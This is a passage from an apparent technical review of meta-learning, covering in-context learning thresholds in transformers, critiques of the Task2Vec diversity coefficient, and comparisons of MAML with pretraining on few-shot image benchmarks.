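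On these tasks, MAML classified 53.7% of new digits correctly after 99 examples, compared with 73.7% for the transformer and 70.3% for ordinary gradient descent without meta-learning. Kirsch and colleagues suggest, only as a possible explanation, that MAML relies mainly on feature reuse, which helps less when tasks vary this much. That would fit the view that narrow benchmarks make feature reuse look more effective than it is.

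Even these tasks may not require the features to adapt. A random matrix of this kind changes the distance between two images by only a few per cent, so a model could compare each query with the examples in the same way in every task. The main comparison has no nearest-neighbour baseline, which would show how well this approach works.

Good fixed features also helped a lot. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the transformer reached 19.4% accuracy after 99 examples. It reached about 45% when given features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, although its own meta-training still used only digits.

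### Learning from context when labels never change

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked what makes a model use its context when it doesn't have to. They trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled Omniglot characters followed by a query, and each character kept the same label throughout training. Under similar conditions, Yin and colleagues had found that MAML memorised the labels and failed on new characters.

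In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight examples came from the query's class. The model could either recall the label from memory or copy it from the context. To find out which it did, Chan and colleagues tested it on two characters absent from training, with four examples of each and newly assigned labels.

The model learned from context more when more of the training sequences were bursty and when training included more classes, with gains as the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600 and again to 12,800. It needed both burstiness and many classes. Giving each class several possible labels or more varied images also helped. Most of these changes make memorising harder, and the models became worse at recalling labels from memory. A model could both learn from context and recall labels when a few classes were very common and most were rare, as with words in natural language.

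This experiment is more relevant to few-shot benchmarks than the regression experiments are, because it uses one of the benchmarks' datasets and shows that the number of classes matters. But the model only needs to find the example most similar to the query and copy its label, much as matching networks do, so it may have learned from the additional classes to compare images rather than to change their features.

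The type of network also matters. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, never learned from context in these experiments. Kirsch and colleagues also got poor results with a recurrent network, which they attribute to its small working memory.

### Does the ability to solve new tasks last?

Later work confirms that more tasks favour general solutions, but disagrees about whether there is a number of tasks beyond which a model never returns to memorising. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu and Letey, 2024) derives a sharp transition from memorising to generalising as the number of tasks grows, in a simplified transformer that can be solved exactly. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also finds separate memorising and generalising phases, and finds that generalising requires more tasks when the inputs have more dimensions.

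Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reproduced the effect in three settings and explain it as a trade-off between simplicity and fit. The general solution is simpler, so networks learn it early. The memorising solution fits the training data better, so networks shift towards it as training continues. With more tasks, the memorising solution becomes more complex and its advantage in fit shrinks, so the switch comes later. The time until the switch grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

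They also dispute the claim that a model above the threshold only gets closer to the general solution. Even with many tasks, their models drifted slowly towards memorising. Their clearest evidence comes from a setting in which the model estimates how often different symbols occur. Raventós and colleagues studied regression and saw no drift when they trained the smaller transformer four times as long. Both findings could be right if the drift is too slow to show up in that time.

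Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two thresholds in the number of training tasks. Their tasks were Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. With fewer than about 94 chains, the model memorised them. With more, it learned to count which symbols had followed the current one earlier in the sequence, a method that works for any chain. But with up to an estimated 7,000 chains, it eventually went back to memorising. Above that, it seemed unable to store the chains.

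The lower threshold depended on which solution the model learned faster. It doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general solution, and rose tenfold when they sped up memorising by giving the model the identity of each chain.

| Experiment | Tasks | Number of training tasks at which the model solves new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, larger model | Linear regression, 8 inputs | 16,384 to 32,768 |
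| Raventós and colleagues, smaller model | Linear regression, 8 inputs | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Kirsch and colleagues | Scrambled digits | At least 8,192 |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains, 10 symbols | About 94 (temporarily), about 7,000 (apparently for good) |

The studies define their thresholds differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but none of them seems to apply to other kinds of task.

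Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, use the data alone to predict when a model learns a general rule and when it specialises. Their documents come from D topics, each with its own frequencies for K words. To specialise in those topics, a model has to learn about D × K numbers. The general rule, which estimates the frequencies from the document itself, involves only K × K numbers, however many topics there are. With 32 words and 512 topics, specialising requires 16,384 numbers and the general rule requires 1,024. The model therefore learns the general rule first, and adding topics lengthens the period before it specialises. The predictions have no fitted parameters, and transformers followed them closely.

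Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, go further and argue that the number of tasks is not what matters. They returned to the regression tasks but used kernel machines, which compare inputs through fixed features and never learn new ones. Their theory predicts that, with only 16 training tasks, the error on new tasks first falls close to that of ridge regression and then rises as the machine memorises. The theory matched experiments with up to 50,000 training sequences.

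In their account, the general solution is roughly an unfinished version of the memorising one. The general solution uses the mean and spread of the training tasks, while the memorising one uses finer details of their distribution. Removing some of those details without changing the number of tasks substantially delayed memorising in transformers. On this view, a large random sample of tasks would also delay memorising, because it has fewer such irregularities.

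Learned features can still be useful. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compared a fixed kernel with a model that learns its features. When the number of tasks rose from 24 to 192, both improved on new tasks, but the kernel became less accurate on its training tasks.

### New tasks from outside the training range

In most of these experiments, the new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead varied how alike the training tasks were. Each regression task was a direction in ten-dimensional space, and training used only directions within a chosen angle of a fixed direction. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the model did well only on tasks in or near the training range. At larger angles, it did about equally well on tasks in every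 direction. When the answers were noisy, the transition came at about 135 degrees.

That extrapolation is smaller than it sounds, because in ten dimensions about 94% of all directions lie within 120 degrees of any given direction, but the hardest test tasks were still at least 55 degrees from any training task. The angle also stayed about the same in three dimensions, where the training range covers only 75% of directions.

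The number of tasks and their variety both mattered. The model did badly even within the training range when it was trained on too few tasks. Training on many similar tasks made it do well within that range but not outside it, which is the clearest evidence that having many tasks is not enough without variety.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation for a simplified transformer. The model can solve new tasks that use directions from training, even in combinations absent from training, but it fails when a task needs a direction that training never used. The theory of shared features has the same limit.

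*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding more tasks from the training distribution can increase the error when the test tasks match that distribution poorly. Varied training tasks also don't protect against every other kind of change. Goddard and colleagues cite studies in which transformers failed when the inputs, or the rule linking inputs to answers, changed after training.

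### What carries over to image benchmarks

If a model can do well in training by recognising familiar tasks, more data from the same tasks may not teach it to solve new ones. That lesson probably carries over to few-shot benchmarks, but the thresholds do not. miniImageNet has far more possible tasks than the experiments in the table, but they all reuse the same 64 classes, whereas Raventós and colleagues drew each task independently. The number of classes may be a better comparison, and 64 is fewer than the smallest number Chan and colleagues tried.

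The regression and Markov-chain experiments also generate unlimited new examples of each task, whereas miniImageNet has a fixed set of photographs. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) comes closer to ordinary benchmarks by training an in-context learner on several small datasets from different domains.

The usual few-shot methods, such as MAML and prototypical networks, have a built-in way of learning from examples. The number of training tasks a model needs to discover one therefore doesn't tell us how many these methods need.

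A transformer adapts through its activations, the values it computes for a particular input, while its weights stay fixed. Freezing the body, as Raghu and colleagues did with MAML, therefore can't show whether a transformer adapts its features. A test would have to check whether the features of the same query image change with the examples around it, and whether accuracy depends on that change.

Even if changing a model's internal summary of a task changes its predictions, that would not prove that the model can learn new tasks. Gibson and colleagues found that their transformer computed a summary of the current task from its context. When they replaced this summary with one from another chain, the model's predictions followed the other chain. But this model had memorised its training chains, so it was using the summary to look up one of them.

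## How varied are the tasks in these benchmarks?

MiniImageNet scores 0.117 and CIFAR-FS 0.100 on the diversity coefficient, the most widely used measure of task diversity, which runs from 0 to 1. Miranda, Wang and colleagues proposed this measure in *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (2022) and concluded that both benchmarks have low diversity. But all the image benchmarks in their follow-up work score between about 0.10 and 0.19, so it is unclear what counts as low. The coefficient also compares tasks only by which parts of one fixed network they rely on, so two tasks can be far apart on this measure without needing different features.

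### Turning a task into a vector

The coefficient needs a distance between tasks, which it gets from a method by Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Task2Vec*. The method turns each task into a list of numbers in four steps:

1. Take a network that is already trained, usually on ImageNet, and keep its body fixed. This is the probe network.
2. Fit a new head to the task's images and labels.
3. For each weight in the body, calculate how sensitive the network's predictions are to that weight.
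4. Average the results within each filter (a group of weights that detects one pattern), which leaves one number per filter.

The sensitivities in step 3 are the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. For a weight wᵢ, the entry is

Fᵢᵢ = E[(∂ log p(y | x) / ∂wᵢ)²]

where x is an image from the task and y is a label drawn from the network's own predictions. If one nudges wᵢ by a small amount δ, the predictions shift by an amount proportional to Fᵢᵢδ². A filter that detects fur should therefore get a high number in a task about dog breeds and a number near zero in a task about vehicles.

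Renumbering the classes doesn't change the vector, and its number of entries depends only on the probe network, so tasks with different numbers of classes can be compared. Achille and colleagues computed vectors for 1,460 tasks. For tasks that involved telling species apart, the vectors tended to be farther apart when the groups were farther apart in the biological family tree.

### From vectors to a coefficient

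The cosine distance between two vectors is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. The diversity coefficient of a benchmark B is the expected distance between two tasks drawn from it:

div(B) = E[d(F₁, F₂)]

Suppose the probe network has only three filters, and three tasks have the vectors P = (2, 2, 1), Q = (2, 1, 2) and R = (0, 3, 4).

- P and Q: 1 − 8/(3 × 3) = 0.111
- P and R: 1 − 10/(3 × 5) = 0.333
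- Q and R: 1 − 11/(3 × 5) = 0.267

The diversity coefficient is the average, 0.237.

Some filters have much larger values than others, so Achille and colleagues divide each entry of both vectors by the sum of the two tasks' entries for that filter before taking the cosine. In the example, this raises the average from 0.237 to 0.465, which nearly doubles the coefficient even though the tasks are the same.

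For the real benchmarks, Miranda and colleagues drew 500 five-way tasks with 20 images per class and compared every pair, which gives 124,750 distances. They didn't separate support and query sets, because the method needs images only to fit the head and compute the sensitivities.

Two tasks would be 0.117 apart if half the filters mattered about 1.66 times as much in the first task as in the second, and the reverse were true for the other half.

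### Values for twenty benchmarks

Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, calculated the coefficient for the training classes of twenty benchmarks. Both probe networks in the table were pretrained on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | ResNet-18 probe | ResNet-34 probe |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 0.106 | 0.089 |
| FC100 | 0.107 | 0.090 |
| Aircraft | 0.110 | 0.093 |
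| miniImageNet | 0.119 | 0.102 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.120 | 0.104 |
| tieredImageNet | 0.124 | 0.105 |
| Delaunay (abstract art) | 0.128 | 0.108 |
| Textures | 0.129 | 0.111 |
| Flowers and textures | 0.135 | 0.119 |
| Flowers | 0.138 | 0.117 |
| Flowers and aircraft | 0.141 | 0.120 |
| Omniglot | 0.167 | 0.139 |
| Meta-Dataset | 0.173 | 0.149 |
| Six unions of four or five datasets, all with Omniglot | 0.170–0.186 | 0.137–0.155 |
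| miniImageNet and Omniglot | 0.188 | 0.161 |

tieredImageNet has more than five times as many training classes as miniImageNet, but its coefficient is only 0.005 higher. This fits the earlier point that splitting classes by category doesn't make the training tasks more varied.

A difference that small may not mean much, because CIFAR-FS itself scored 0.100 in the 2022 paper and 0.106 in the 2023 paper, both times with a pretrained ResNet-18. The 2022 paper gives a margin of error of ±0.00002, presumably because it treats the 124,750 distances as independent, although they come from 500 tasks. The margins in the 2023 paper are about a hundred times wider but still don't cover the change for CIFAR-FS.

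*Exploring the Efficacy of Meta-Learning* (Selva, Vittayaareekul and Miranda, 2025) reports 0.159 for Omniglot and 0.171 to 0.180 for four of the larger unions, close to the 2023 values. It also reports 0.119 for the union of miniImageNet and Omniglot, which scored 0.188 in 2023. That row is probably mislabelled, because 0.119 is miniImageNet's own value and the table has no row for miniImageNet.

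### From zero diversity to low diversity

An earlier version of the 2022 paper, *The Curse of Zero Task Diversity* (Miranda, Wang and Koyejo, 2021), reported that miniImageNet had no diversity at all. It used a different measure under the same name. This measure used CCA, CKA and similar methods to compare the features that one fixed network produced for images from two tasks, without using the labels. Every distance was zero to about seven decimal places, whether the network had been trained with MAML, trained in the ordinary way or not trained at all.

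The 2022 version replaced this measure with Task2Vec, so the change from "zero" to "low" reflects a new measure rather than new data.

The zeros are hard to believe. CCA and CKA compare two sets of features for the *same* images. With different photographs in arbitrary order, the distances should be large, and certainly not exactly zero for an untrained network. An error in the calculation seems more likely than an effect of having too many features. CCA does find a perfect match when there are more features than images, and the 2022 paper's appendix warns of artificially high similarity when the number of features is very large, but that can't explain why CKA also gave zero.

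### Low compared with what?

Miranda and colleagues call the 2022 values low because cosine distance can range from 0 to 1, but neither end of that range is a realistic reference point for image tasks. Two tasks would be at distance 1 only if they relied on entirely separate filters, and almost any two image tasks share some filters, such as those for edges.

The lower end is just as doubtful, as the 2022 paper's own synthetic tests show. Each class was a bell curve, and the task was to identify which curve a number came from. When the curves were almost identical, so that all tasks were practically the same, the coefficient was still 0.247, more than twice miniImageNet's. It rose to 0.546 when the curves hardly overlapped.

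These tests used a small untrained probe network, so their values can't be compared directly with those for photographs. Across seven synthetic benchmarks, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.99 with a distance calculated directly from the curves, so it does rise with real differences. But its lowest value in practice can be far above zero. For miniImageNet, one could estimate that value by repeatedly drawing new photographs of the same five classes and measuring the distance between the resulting tasks. If it were 0.10, most of miniImageNet's 0.117 would be noise.

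In *Beyond Scale*, Miranda, Lee and colleagues (2023) did set reference points for text. Text made almost entirely of one repeated word fragment scored 0.0525, and completely random text scored 0.4037. Real collections of training text scored between 0.15 and 0.25, which they call high. On the 0-to-1 scale they had used for images, those values would count as low too. The random text also shows that the most diverse data possible may be useless.

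The 2023 paper on images no longer relies on the 0-to-1 scale. It counts a benchmark as low in diversity if it scores below 0.146 with the ResNet-18 probe. That cutoff is about the average of the twenty benchmarks, so whether a benchmark counts as low depends on which others are in the comparison. Every benchmark above the cutoff, including Meta-Dataset, contains Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, and none below it does. Any comparison of high and low diversity in that paper is therefore also a comparison of benchmarks with and without handwritten characters.

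### How much the probe network matters

Changing the probe network can nearly halve the coefficient. The 2022 paper tried four:

| Probe network | miniImageNet | CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.117 | 0.100 |
| ResNet-18, random weights | 0.096 | 0.103 |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 0.100 | 0.085 |
| ResNet-34, random weights | 0.062 | 0.064 |

Miranda and colleagues take the similar results as evidence that the measure is robust, since all the values are low. But miniImageNet measures as more varied than CIFAR-FS with pretrained probes and slightly less varied with random ones. The pretrained probes had already been trained on miniImageNet's classes, so they may simply be better at detecting differences between them.

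Achille and colleagues had also found that Task2Vec's performance depends on the probe network. When they used it to choose a feature extractor for each new task, the extractors chosen with a ResNet probe made about 10% more errors than the best available ones. Those chosen with VGG-13, an older design, made 38% more.

### Why does Omniglot score above photographs?

Omniglot contains only black-and-white characters drawn in much the same style, yet it has a higher diversity coefficient than any single set of photographs. Miranda and colleagues point out that it has more than 1,000 visual concepts. More classes do make tasks overlap less. Two 5-way tasks share at least one class about 34% of the time with 64 classes and about 2% of the time with 1,200. But the figure is down to 7% with tieredImageNet's 351 classes, and tieredImageNet's coefficient is hardly higher than miniImageNet's. The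 number of classes therefore can't be the main reason for Omniglot's high coefficient.

The probe network is a more likely explanation. It learned its filters from photographs, and many of those filters have little to do with pen strokes. Such a filter's apparent importance in a given Omniglot task may be largely due to chance, but the scaling step gives it as much weight as any other filter. Using a probe trained on characters would test this.

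Omniglot's tasks are also very easy, which may raise its coefficient. When a network is confident in its predictions, the sensitivities shrink towards zero, so noise could make up more of what remains. Cosine distance ignores a vector's length, so it doesn't discount these smaller vectors. Omniglot and the flower photographs are the two single datasets on which a pretrained network is most accurate, and they have the highest coefficients. The synthetic tests have the same problem, since moving the curves apart made the tasks easier as well as more varied.

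Even if Omniglot's tasks are more varied, they don't seem to need feature adaptation. ANIL, which keeps the network's body fixed during a task, scored higher than MAML on Omniglot.

### Distant tasks can share the same features

The earlier linear example shows why a high coefficient doesn't imply a need to adapt. All tasks in that example share one two-feature body and differ only in their heads. The predictions' sensitivity to the weights that compute a feature is proportional to the square of the head's weight on that feature.

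For heads (1, 0) and (0, 1), the Task2Vec vectors are also (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their distance is 1, the maximum, even though the same body solves both tasks perfectly. For heads (1, 1) and (1, −1), squaring removes the minus sign, so the vectors are identical and their distance is 0, but a model needs both tasks to learn the whole body. The coefficient can therefore miss variety that helps a model learn good features, and it doesn't measure variety that would force the model to change them.

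Task2Vec distances are also an unreliable guide to whether features suited to one task will suit another. For each of 50 species-classification tasks, Achille and colleagues picked the feature extractor whose training task was nearest. These picks made 42.5% more errors than the best choices, while always using a general ImageNet network resulted in only 30.2% more. On a broader mix of tasks, the nearest extractors did better than the general network, with 40.3% more errors than the best choices against 75.7% more. A modified distance that also favours extractors trained on complex tasks did much better on both sets, but the diversity coefficient uses the unmodified one.

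### Scoring the sampling instead of the dataset

Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022), in *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning*, measure how varied a sampler's choices are, where a sampler is the rule that picks the next training tasks. They represent each class by a vector from a trained prototypical network and define the diversity of a set of vectors as the squared volume of the slanted box that has those vectors as its edges. For two vectors of length 1, this is the squared sine of the angle between them: 1 at a right angle, 0.25 at 30 degrees and 0 if they coincide.

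They apply this at several levels. They use "task diversity" to mean the diversity of the classes within a task, though the term usually refers to variety between tasks. They then average a task's class vectors to get a vector for the task, use the task vectors in a training batch to calculate the batch's diversity, and combine several batches to score the sampler.

The diversity scores are scaled so that ordinary random sampling scores 1 on every dataset. On Omniglot, repeating one task throughout training scored 0, favouring tasks on which the model did poorly scored 1.69, and two samplers designed to pick varied classes scored 12.40 and 12.86. Because of this scaling, the scores can't be used to compare how varied Omniglot and miniImageNet are.

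Kumar and colleagues argue that their measure takes less computation than distances between all pairs of tasks, doesn't depend on the batch size and can be applied at each level separately. Their results cast some doubt on the claim about batch size. One sampler draws a new random task at every step but puts only one task in each batch. It scored 0.00, even though over a long training run it would cover the same range of tasks as ordinary sampling. The top two scores are not very informative either, because those samplers choose sets of classes with a probability proportional to the same squared volume.

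### Counting distinct tasks, and other newer measures

The average distance between tasks is a poor measure of how many kinds of task a benchmark contains. The union of miniImageNet and Omniglot scores 0.188, but adding CIFAR-FS, flowers and aircraft lowers the score to 0.170. If each dataset is equally common, the share of pairs that combine a photograph task with a character task falls from half with two datasets to 32% with five. Adding new kinds of photograph task can therefore lower the average if photograph tasks are closer to one another than to character tasks.

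The Vendi Score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng proposed in 2022, is better suited to counting distinct tasks. It calculates the effective number of distinct items from a table of their similarities. Suppose tasks fall into equal groups, identical within a group and entirely different between groups. Going from four groups to 1,000 raises the Vendi Score from 4 to 1,000 but the average distance only from 0.75 to 0.999. As Miranda and colleagues point out, the score is slower to compute and leaves open the harder problem of how to represent a task, but one could calculate it from Task2Vec vectors.

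*Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks* (2025) applies the Vendi Score to exercises written by a language model and checks the score against experts' groupings of the exercises. It also counts the distinct exercises, including only those that are valid, relevant and understandable. A similar rule for few-shot benchmarks would keep useless tasks from raising measured diversity the way random text does.

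*Fishers for Free?* (2025) reduces the computation Task2Vec needs by estimating the sensitivities from squared gradients that common training methods already track. In a test of which dataset to train on before a given language task, this estimate ranked the candidates slightly better than the usual calculation. *Model Selection with Model Zoo via Graph Learning* (2024) found that a simpler description of the images, which ignores the labels, worked about as well as Task2Vec for choosing a pretrained model on most datasets. This suggests that the kind of image often matters more than the labels.

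Researchers who study in-context learning can define task diversity without a probe network because they design the tasks themselves, but their definitions differ. Goddard and colleagues measure how much of the space of possible tasks the training tasks cover. Kwon and colleagues hold that coverage fixed and call training diverse if the tasks come from several groups instead of one, where each group has its own typical directions. By the first definition, adding groups would not change diversity unless they covered new parts of the space.

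## Does more varied training favour meta-learning over pretraining?

The evidence that more varied training favours meta-learning over pretraining is weak. In the largest comparison, pretraining had a small average lead on benchmarks with a low diversity coefficient, and MAML had a small average lead on those with a high one. But these leads depend heavily on which results are averaged, and the pattern is mostly reversed among individual image datasets. In experiments that changed how training tasks combine a fixed set of classes, extra variety rarely helped meta-learning.

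### A matched comparison on miniImageNet

Earlier comparisons of meta-learning and pretraining often used different networks and training settings for the two methods. In 2022, Miranda and colleagues tried to remove those differences by giving MAML and the pretraining baseline the same network and optimizer, and training both until their learning curves levelled off.

The table shows accuracy on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks with a small convolutional network.

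| Training of the body | Five MAML steps at test time | Logistic regression on fixed features |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 62.4 ± 1.6% | 59.7 ± 1.4% |
| Ordinary training | 25.1 ± 1.0% | 60.1 ± 1.4% |
| None (random weights) | 34.2 ± 1.2% | 40.2 ± 1.3% |

(The 25.1% says little about the pretrained features, because for that test the team attached the head that MAML had learned for its own body.)

MAML scored 62.4% with its own adaptation method, and pretraining scored 60.1% with a fitted head. The two intervals overlap, and Miranda and colleagues conclude that the methods are equivalent. But intervals can overlap even when a difference is reliable. If the two sets of test tasks are independent, MAML's lead is 2.3 points with a margin of error of √(1.64² + 1.37²), or about 2.1 points, which just excludes zero.

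Even an interval that included zero would not prove that the methods are equal. To show that they are close enough, researchers must choose the largest difference that would not matter and check that every difference in the interval is smaller. With 100 test tasks, this experiment could not rule out a difference of one point. The margins of error also reflect only the choice of test tasks, and another training run might have changed either score.

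Using the same settings for both methods also doesn't guarantee that each performs as well as it can. MAML came within a point of its usual score, but the baseline was 11 points below Tian and colleagues' result for a four-layer network with twice as many filters. The extra filters may explain some of that gap, and so may the optimizer, since Miranda and colleagues chose Adam partly because the main alternative often makes MAML's training unstable.

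The team ran four such comparisons, with two networks on miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS. The intervals overlapped in three of them, and pretraining did worse in the fourth. The settings differed slightly in some cases. With the larger network on miniImageNet, for example, the learning rate followed a schedule for pretraining but not for MAML. Training compute differed much more. With the small network on miniImageNet, pretraining took about 3 hours on one GPU and MAML took about 30 hours on four.

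Miranda and colleagues also tried networks with 4, 8, 16 and 32 filters per layer, to check whether the methods matched only when the network was large. The methods' scores were close at every size.

Miranda and colleagues then compared the features of the two networks layer by layer, using four measures of distance. The bodies differed far more than MAML's body changes during adaptation. The distance generally grew with depth, then fell sharply at the head, where it was about zero on one measure. They infer that the two methods learn different features but make similar predictions. Some similarity at the head is expected because both heads had just learned to separate the same five classes. Counting how often the two networks gave an image the same label would test the similarity of their predictions more directly.

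So the two methods learned different features despite the low diversity, which at most let both sets of features perform about equally well.

### Pretraining pulls ahead on varied synthetic tasks

To test the effect of greater diversity, the 2022 paper compared the two methods on seven benchmarks made of its synthetic bell-curve tasks, with five curves per task and ten examples of each. The standard deviation of the curves' centres ranged from 0.01 in the least diverse benchmark to 1,000 in the most diverse, while the width of the curves was always about 1.

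Pretraining and MAML did equally well when task diversity was low, but pretraining outperformed MAML as diversity rose. If varied tasks reward learning to adapt, one would expect MAML to do better instead.

But the design may have put MAML at a disadvantage. Moving the curves apart also increased the inputs from near zero to the thousands. MAML adapted to them in five gradient steps of a fixed size, while the baseline's logistic regression could run until it found the best fit. Rescaling the inputs would show whether the gap came from diversity or from the size of the inputs.

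### Twenty-one benchmarks and Cohen's d

In 2023, Miranda and colleagues extended the comparison to 21 benchmarks, apparently the twenty image benchmarks whose coefficients they had calculated plus a collection of web text (on which the methods did not differ). They wanted a measure that would not make a tiny difference look important just because the number of test tasks was large. They chose Cohen's d:

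d = (mean accuracy of pretraining − mean accuracy of MAML) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation of accuracy across tasks. On miniImageNet, pretraining scored 71.9% and first-order MAML (the cheaper version) scored 68.5%. With s at about 8.2 points, d is 3.4/8.2, or 0.41. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The team named a winner only if d exceeded 0.01/s in either direction. Since d also has s in its denominator, the two cancel, and the result depends only on whether the mean accuracies differ by more than one percentage point.

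That threshold is often smaller than the margin of error. On a combined dataset of aircraft, flowers, textures and Omniglot, pretraining scored 75.6%, MAML with five steps 74.5%, and MAML with ten steps 77.9%, each with a margin of about 2.2 points. Under the rule, pretraining therefore beats MAML with five steps but loses to MAML with ten.

This table counts the verdicts for the image benchmarks on either side of the team's 0.146 cutoff for diversity:

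| | Pretraining better | MAML better | No difference | Average d where one method won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0.09 for pretraining |
| High diversity | 6 | 18 | 18 | 0.105 for MAML |

Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that both averages are well below the usual threshold for even a small effect. The averages also exclude every comparison counted as a tie under the rule. Including all 42 high-diversity comparisons reduces MAML's average lead from 0.105 to about 0.035. Two of the excluded results, which favoured pretraining by 0.58 and 0.47, came from Omniglot, where both methods score about 99% and a difference of less than a point can be large relative to the spread. Half of the 24 high-diversity comparisons with a winner also come from a single union of four datasets, which the team tested with eight network sizes.

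A check based on confidence intervals was less favourable to MAML. It covered five large unions, each tested with five and ten MAML steps. Eight of the ten comparisons showed no difference, and the other two came from the same union.

### Large differences behind small averages

The low-diversity average is close to zero because large differences in opposite directions cancel out. The next table shows d for each single dataset, with MAML taking five steps at test time. Positive values favour pretraining and negative values favour MAML.

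| Dataset | Diversity coefficient | Against first-order MAML | Against full MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 0.106 | −0.27 | −0.60 |
| FC100 | 0.107 | −0.25 | −0.80 |
| Aircraft | 0.110 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| miniImageNet | 0.119 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Birds | 0.120 | −0.57 | −1.04 |
| tieredImageNet | 0.124 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Delaunay (abstract art) | 0.128 | 1.29 | 0.91 |
| Textures | 0.129 | 1.33 | 1.24 |
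| Flowers | 0.138 | 1.22 | 0.38 |

On birds, full MAML scored 85.7% and pretraining 78.5%. On textures, pretraining scored 61.0% and first-order MAML 51.1%. These gaps would matter much more than an average of 0.09 to anyone choosing a method for one of these datasets.

The result also depends on the version of MAML. Over these nine datasets, with both five and ten steps, pretraining led first-order MAML by an average of 0.24 but trailed full MAML by 0.02. Pretraining's lead at low diversity therefore comes from the comparisons with first-order MAML.

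The table lists the datasets in order of diversity, and the trend is the opposite of the one in the paper's conclusion. MAML did better on the three least diverse datasets, and pretraining did better on the four most diverse. Across all nine, the correlation between the diversity coefficient and pretraining's average advantage is 0.81. Adding the two low-diversity unions, flowers with aircraft and flowers with textures, lowers it to about 0.60. Nine datasets are too few to show that variety favours pretraining, especially as they differ in many other ways, but the trend agrees with the synthetic experiments.

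The 2023 paper presents its findings as completing the 2022 paper's account, even though the synthetic results had favoured pretraining at high diversity. The results may differ because moving the curves apart and adding handwritten characters, which both raise the coefficient, need not affect pretraining and meta-learning in the same way.

Comparing each union with the datasets it combines gives MAML better support. When aircraft, flowers, abstract art and Omniglot were tested separately, pretraining led by 1.5 points on average, but MAML led by 0.6 points on their union. Of the seven unions with Omniglot that allow this comparison, six shifted towards MAML by about one to four points, and the seventh hardly changed.

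This is the best evidence in the paper that merging datasets helps MAML, but it is rough. The margin of error for a single union is up to about three points, and the unions share many of the same datasets. Merging also adds classes, which might explain the shift even if variety has no effect. The ResNet-12 in these tests had only 1.4 million parameters, and Huisman and colleagues suggest that a small network struggles to store features for every training class.

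The effect sizes also make the differences in accuracy on the unions seem smaller than they are. On a union of five datasets, MAML with ten steps led by 5.3 points, with a d of 0.31. On birds, first-order MAML led by only 4.2 points, but d was 0.57. The union mixes easy characters with harder photographs, so accuracy varies more from task to task, and dividing by that larger spread shrinks d.

The baseline was again weaker than in other papers. It scored 71.9% on miniImageNet, almost 8 points below Tian and colleagues' score with a ResNet-12. A better-trained baseline might have changed many of these conclusions.

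### Do more diverse datasets give higher accuracy?

Selva and colleagues looked for a relationship between diversity and accuracy across twelve of these datasets. They fitted a straight line for each of five configurations and reported R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for. R² was 0.15 for pretraining, 0.15 and 0.17 for first-order MAML with ten and five steps, and 0.42 and 0.40 for full MAML. They conclude that MAML makes better use of diverse data.

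R² can't show how much extra diversity helps, because it measures how closely the points follow the line, not how steep the line is. With twelve points, R² also has to reach about 0.33 to be significant under the usual test, so only the two values for full MAML are significant.

Selva and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control the amount of training data, but reply that the diversity coefficient does not depend on dataset size. Accuracy does depend on it, so the larger datasets could have higher accuracy for reasons unrelated to diversity. Task difficulty is an even more obvious problem. In Miranda and colleagues' tests, pretraining scored 99% on Omniglot and 44% on FC100. Omniglot and the unions that contain it have high diversity coefficients and also contain many easy tasks, which alone could produce a positive correlation between diversity and accuracy, even if diversity had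 no effect on learning.

### Repeating the same training tasks

A cleaner test would vary the training tasks and keep the images and test tasks the same. Kumar and colleagues did this by changing only the sampler that picks the training tasks. They tried eight samplers with six meta-learning methods on Omniglot, miniImageNet, tieredImageNet and Meta-Dataset. They did not test pretraining, so the results can show whether variety helps meta-learning but not whether it helps meta-learning more than it helps pretraining.

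The table shows accuracy on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks for four of the methods. One of them, CNAPs, uses an extra network to adjust the body to each task.

| Training tasks | MAML | Prototypical networks | MetaOptNet | CNAPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (the usual sampler) | 48.9% | 48.6% | 55.0% | 64.5% |
| One task, repeated throughout | 36.7% | 37.8% | 36.6% | 46.5% |
| One batch of tasks, repeated throughout | 48.8% | 47.3% | 53.5% | 60.9% |
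| New task for each batch, repeated within it | 48.2% | 47.7% | 50.6% | 64.1% |
| New task for each batch, used once | 41.8% | 41.4% | 39.1% | 45.5% |
| Hard tasks favoured | 48.3% | 47.5% | 47.1% | 59.6% |
| Dissimilar classes, chosen with a pretrained network | 48.1% | 47.2% | 52.7% | 63.3% |
| Dissimilar classes, chosen with the model in training | 49.0% | 46.7% | 48.3% | 61.4% |

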